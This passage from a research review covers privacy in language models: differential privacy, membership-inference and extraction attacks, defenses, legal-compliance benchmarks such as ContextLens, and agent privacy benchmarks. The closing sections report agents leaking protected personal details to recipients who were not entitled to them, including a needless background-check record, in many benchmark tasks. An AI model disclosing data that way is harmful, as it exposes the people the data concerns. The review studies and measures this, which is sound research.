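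Later tests found the opposite. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked Pythia 1B, an open model, after prefix tuning without DP. Their strongest attack had an AUC of 100%, and even a simple one exceeded 90%. They trained 130 million parameters for prefix tuning, whereas Li and colleagues trained values for only 15 artificial words, so how much is trained may matter more than what the method is called. Marek and colleagues contradict themselves on extraction, calling prefix tuning the most vulnerable method in one place and the least vulnerable in another. The clinic shouldn't rely on prefix tuning for privacy.

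### Were the attacks too weak?

Li and colleagues also conclude that real attacks are much weaker than the ones differential privacy is designed to stop. This could be due to the models or to the attacks they chose. For GPT-2, they used a simple membership attack that compares the tuned model's confidence with the original model's.

Marek and colleagues ran a similar attack on models tuned with ε = 8 and got average AUCs of 50% to 58%, depending on the tuning method and on how closely the data resembled the pre-training text. They then ran a stronger attack on the same models, using a "shadow" model they had trained in the same way on other records from the same source. This attack got average AUCs of 63% to 90%, so the first attack alone would have made the models seem much safer.

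However, the higher figures may overstate the leakage. If the researchers split the records into members and non-members at random, DP also limits the AUC. Swapping a member with a non-member changes two records, so, ignoring δ, the expected AUC is at most e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)). This is 55% at ε = 0.1, yet Marek and colleagues report values as high as 80%. Some of the signal must come from something other than the tuned model's leakage, perhaps differences between the two sets of records. The attacker also needs other records from the same private source. Marek and colleagues found that attacks without them were close to guessing at ε = 8.

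A lack of shadow models can't explain all the weak attack results in PrivLM-Bench. Li and colleagues used 128 shadow models to attack BERT and RoBERTa. Without differential privacy, the attack worked to some extent on RoBERTa but not on BERT, and they list the BERT failure as a limitation of their attack.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a strong attack on pre-training data, using over 4,000 models they had trained as references. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed under 70% when the target models had seen each text only once, as is common in pre-training. For one small model, the AUC rose from 62.0% to 74.4% when they trained it twice on half as much text. This supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that repeated passes make fine-tuning riskier than pre-training. PrivLM-Bench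 used five passes. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a good result against one attack is weak evidence of a good result against the other.

An average over ordinary records can also hide a serious risk to unusual ones. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) looked for canaries that a model would memorize easily. They had a language model write texts in the style of the private data, with its randomness turned up so that the texts were odd but mostly readable. They planted these among the Enron emails and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The new canaries gave much stronger signs of memorization than earlier designs, even though the membership attack compared the tuned model with the untuned one, much as Li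 and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 did. The results show that PrivLM-Bench's fixed sentences and average scores could miss the risk to the patient with the most unusual file, but they don't show that DP fails, because the main results concern models trained without it.

Canary audits of DP models remain hard to interpret. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) used them to estimate a lower bound on ε for GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the Enron emails. The estimates were mostly meaningful for full fine-tuning, but not always for LoRA. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that audits using a single training run, which need much less compute, still detect less than audits using many. If an audit finds little leakage in the clinic's model, that could mean the model is safe or that the audit was too weak to detect the leakage.

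### Training with privacy from the start

Private fine-tuning does not protect data that the model has already memorized. If the original model had learned Velt's number from the music school's web page, it could still reveal the number after the clinic's private fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues counted the passages from the pre-training data that Pythia 1B could reproduce word for word. It could still reproduce more than 460 after most kinds of tuning, and about 430 after prefix tuning with a very strict ε of 0.1.

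Google responded by using DP-SGD throughout pre-training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2, which limits the probability ratio to about 7.4 instead of 2,981. Google's researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences. All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which Google had trained without DP, had memorized some passages.

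VaultGemma's training with DP came with a large loss of accuracy. The model answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 with the same number of parameters. Its developers compare it to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average factual accuracy on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. DP may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used an older design and training recipe.

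Even this guarantee has the weakness that the canaries exposed, because it covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. If Velt's number appeared in seven sequences, the exponent would grow from 2 to 14, and the permitted ratio would grow from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

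## Which other defenses exist, and can a model judge what is private?

Differential privacy does not stop a chatbot from looking up Nora Velt's phone number on the web, or a provider from logging a letter she typed that contains it. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, Li and colleagues suggested that developers remove personal details from training text, reject requests for them, and check answers before users see them. In their survey, they add encryption, federated learning and unlearning, and conclude that the defenses available by 2024 were not yet adequate.

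### Removing, screening and encrypting personal data

Developers can clean training text with a program that recognizes names, places and number formats and deletes or replaces whatever it finds. If the program catches "555-0142", the model cannot memorize it. But such programs miss things, as CommonPool's face-blurring tool did. Removal also gives little protection to details that a model can guess, such as the email addresses in Luo and colleagues' 2026 tests.

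Unlearning means trying to remove a memorized detail from a model by changing its parameters instead of retraining it from scratch. The main difficulty is checking that the detail is gone. Li and colleagues describe tests in which attackers looked for deleted information in the model's internal states or asked for it in different words. One unlearning experiment in their survey cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Vicuna from 82.6% to 7.7%, but it removed harmful knowledge, not personal details. A developer also cannot count on ordinary fine-tuning to overwrite Velt's number, since Pythia 1B could still reproduce pre-training passages after fine-tuning in Marek and colleagues' 2026 tests.

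Screening works on a finished model. One program checks the intention behind each request, and another checks the answer for private details. Screening can catch a number the model found by searching, which removal and unlearning cannot. A jailbreak may still disguise the request, and Li and colleagues point out that resisting jailbreaks conflicts with training models to follow instructions, because a jailbreak is a set of instructions. Filters can also reveal what was in the training data. If a provider blocks every answer that repeats its training text, an attacker who gets the model to write "Nora Velt, 555-0142" and sees the answer blocked learns that the record was in that text. In their survey, Li and colleagues list filters on training data, requests and answers among the parts of a system that can help membership inference in this way.

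Encrypted inference protects what users send. With homomorphic encryption, Velt's computer encrypts her letter, the provider runs the model on the encrypted text, and only she can decrypt the result. In secure multi-party computation, her computer splits each number representing the letter into random pieces that add up to it, and sends each piece to a different server. No single server can read the letter, but together they can compute the answer. Either method would have made logs like DeepSeek's much less revealing.

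Running a language model on split or encrypted numbers is slow. Additions are easy, but the model also needs harder operations such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Some researchers replace these with simpler formulas, which can lower the model's accuracy and require retraining. Others leave the model unchanged and design faster protocols, with smaller gains in speed. By the survey's 2024 revision, researchers had run a model with 7 billion parameters on split or encrypted numbers. Encryption doesn't prevent a model from revealing what it has memorized, and a provider that can't read requests will find it hard to screen them.

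Federated learning keeps Velt's file inside her clinic, but attackers can recover text from the gradients the clinic shares. Adding differential privacy reduces this leakage but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Without differential privacy, the trained model can still memorize her number.

The 2023 study also advises individuals to keep private details off the internet, restrict who can see their posts, and use different names on different platforms. Using different names now protects people less, because agents can match some pseudonymous accounts to their owners.

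### Why the group turned to context

Most of these measures require someone to decide what counts as private, and commercial products often do this by searching for fixed types of data. Li and colleagues came to think that this blocks both too much and too little. A filter that removes every location prevents a chatbot from helping someone find a nearby restaurant, and one that removes every phone number prevents a novelist from giving a character one. Yet a chatbot may still be able to work out where a user lives and what illness they have from a long conversation in which no single message contains anything private.

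The group's alternative is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. Suppose Velt's doctor sends her blood test to a specialist. The theory describes this flow with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about (Velt);
- the sender (her doctor);
- the recipient (the specialist);
- the type of information (a blood test result);
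- the transmission principle, the terms on which it passes (in confidence, for her treatment).

If the doctor sends the same result to Velt's employer, only the recipient has changed, but the flow now violates her privacy. A filter that looks for medical data would treat the two emails alike. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a norm that leaves out any of the five parameters is incomplete and ambiguous. For example, "Doctors may share test results" doesn't specify the recipient, so it can't settle either case.

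The group takes its privacy norms from law. Its first two projects, GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist, both from 2024, used HIPAA, the American law on health records. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes GoldCoin as generating cases from HIPAA's provisions to test models' legal reasoning, and Privacy Checklist as turning the law into a checklist for detecting violations.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 6,348 cases under three laws. A model reads a description of each case and decides whether the law permits the conduct, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The 211 HIPAA cases come from GoldCoin. Another 3,137 cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and 3,000 concern the EU's AI Act. When prompted directly, GPT-4o-mini judged 92.0% of the GDPR cases correctly but only 73.8% of the AI Act cases.

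Looking up the law did not reliably help. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, legal text found by keyword search, its accuracy rose from 77.6% to 88.3% on HIPAA but fell from 85.3% to 76.6% on the GDPR. Results improved when they supplied the correct five parameters and the provisions that applied, so part of the difficulty is finding the right law.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, trained a model on these cases instead. They collected and checked worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then fine-tuned the much smaller OpenThinker-7B on them. Next they applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy on the three laws rose from 79.7% to 88.3%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 86.5%. The 17.6-point gain that the paper advertises is measured against an older model.

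Almost all of the improvement came from copying the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning added 0.9 points, or three more correct GDPR cases out of 628 and one more HIPAA case out of about 43. It helped more on questions about who the sender or recipient was, raising average accuracy from 71.8% to 75.3%. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a model gets the same reward when it reaches the right answer for a bad reason.

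### How ContextLens reaches a verdict

*ContextLens*, the group's 2026 paper, starts from a weakness in all this work, which is that a short description often omits facts that would decide the case. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms of use. Most models would classify this as valid consent, but if the person is a child under 13 in the European Union, the consent has no legal force without a guardian's approval.

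ContextLens therefore never asks the model for a verdict. It asks about individual provisions of the GDPR, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to each. The provisions fall into four groups:

1. Scope: does the GDPR apply at all (Articles 2 and 3)?
2. Special conditions, such as those for children, health data, criminal records and employment.
3. Common provisions, which include the lawful grounds for using data and people's rights over it.
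4. General principles, such as fairness and using no more data than necessary (Article 5).

Fixed rules then combine the answers. One lawful ground, such as consent or a contract, is enough, but the general principles must all hold. When groups conflict, the one earlier in the list takes precedence. For Velt's blood test, the conditions on health data would override the ordinary lawful grounds. Some legal scholars dispute this reading of the law and think a clinic must satisfy both. If no provision clearly permits the conduct, the verdict is "prohibited". ContextLens also lists every "not sure" answer as a missing fact.

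For the AI Act, Li and colleagues rebuilt an online compliance checker, in which each answer leads to another question and eventually to a verdict. The model answers the questions from the description, and a program uses each answer to select the next question or the verdict.

| Model | AI Act, plain question | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, plain question | GDPR, ContextLens | Average, plain question | Average, ContextLens |
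|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's average of 90.0% was the highest of any model and method in the paper. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with ContextLens than without it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5 also did worse with ContextLens, but only compared with giving it relevant legal text, which produced an average of 85.8%. Compared with asking a plain question, ContextLens raised GPT-5's average but lowered its GDPR score.

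### What the scores mean

GPT-4o-mini's whole gain comes from the AI Act cases, which favor ContextLens. Li and colleagues created these cases by listing chains of answers to the online checker that ContextLens uses, then having GPT-4o write a story to fit each chain. ContextLens asks a model the checker's questions and follows the same paths, so a high score shows that the model can recover the answers behind a story. Real situations aren't written to fit a set of answers, so the gain may not carry over to them.

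On the GDPR test cases, always answering "prohibited" would score 76%, because 478 of the 628 cases have that label. DeepSeek-R1 with ContextLens scores 80.9%, which is only 30 more correct answers. Most models can still tell the two labels apart. On a measure that gives both labels equal weight, GPT-4o-mini with ContextLens scores 88%, while always answering "prohibited" scores about 43%.

But this skill may not be purely legal reasoning. The prohibited GDPR cases are real, while the permitted ones come from company privacy policies and synthetic text, so a model could learn to distinguish reports of wrongdoing from companies' descriptions of themselves. *Privacy Conductor* says PrivaCI-Bench's labels rest on court rulings, but no court ruled on the permitted GDPR cases.

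Li and colleagues ran three models, which flagged at least one missing fact in 98% to 100% of cases and averaged about five to seven per case. Two graduate students with legal training agreed almost perfectly with the models about a sample of these facts, but the models agreed poorly with one another about which GDPR facts were missing (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Both results make sense if the students were judging whether each suggestion was plausible. With 32 GDPR provisions to ask about, any short description will leave something out, and much of what is missing won't affect the verdict.

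In one test case, labeled "permitted", Microsoft updates its privacy policy and tells its users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found no sign of consent and could not tell whether a contract made the data use necessary, so ContextLens answered "prohibited". Li and colleagues count this as an error but concede that "prohibited" may be correct. If the description doesn't settle the case, a model can match the label only by guessing what the labeler assumed. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) had already argued that neither a person nor a computer can make such judgments without information from outside the text.

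Li and colleagues defend "prohibited" as the default because permitting a violation does more harm than flagging something acceptable. They also say a person should review such verdicts. That is reasonable, but DeepSeek-R1 fell back on the default in 26 cases, and their figures imply that the default was right in only 7 of them.

### Is the law the right standard?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) object to this whole line of research in *Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, first titled "Contextual integrity washing". They argue that researchers borrow the theory's name without accepting its basic tenets, which can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. They also fault experiments for ignoring how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a question and the order of the options. They cite GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist, among other works.

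*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that many systems take fixed norms from legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgment, even though laws don't always match the norms people live by. Suppose Velt tells a friend about her diagnosis and the friend tells Velt's employer. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so the correct legal answer may well be "not applicable". Most people would still say the friend violated her privacy.

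The group has not really replied to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, whom Li and colleagues cite in *PrivaCI-Bench* only as a survey of the field. The section of *ContextLens* on sensitivity to prompts varies the random seed between runs, not the wording of the prompt. The group could fairly say that companies have to obey the law whatever its faults, and that a court's ruling is a better label than a researcher's opinion. These arguments support the narrower claim that its models judge legal compliance.

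The critics propose an audit. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) measures how appropriate a model's responses make various information flows appear, and compares the results with expected values, which someone still has to set.

### From judging a disclosure to preventing one

A model that can recognize an improper disclosure may still make one. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) examined the internal states of four small open models. A simple classifier could use these states to separate proper from improper information flows almost perfectly on the paper's own examples, though less well on an outside test. Yet Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-played situations. Sharing was appropriate in half of them, so the rate in the other half may have been much higher. Adjusting the model's internal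 states along three of the theory's parameters reduced the overall rate to 5%.

Agents have more opportunities to disclose private information because they read a user's files and write to other people. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, calendars and other applications. Many of the scenarios come from PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens, another privacy benchmark. Each task includes some details the agent may share and others it should not. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record that the update didn't need.

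The twelve agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks, but they often leaked protected details. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, revealing at least one protected detail in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4%. The rate also depended on the software running the model, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in another program, OpenClaw.

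Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to make leaks more likely, without asking for protected details, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The differences between types of data are more informative. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were best at protecting data that a simple filter would also recognize, and worst when the harm of a leak depends on who receives the data.

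In other tests, models also shared personal information inappropriately. *CIMemories* (2026) gave models memories of past conversations with invented users, and found that leading models revealed up to 69% of personal attributes in settings where sharing them was inappropriate. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations and found that models shared information with people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

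Training a model on what to disclose seems to help. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) substantially reduced improper disclosures by training on only about 700 synthetic examples. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which tests what assistants do with their tools. However, as *Privacy Conductor* points out, disclosure still depends on the model's output, which may change from one run to the next. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times instead of once, the share of tasks with a leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.
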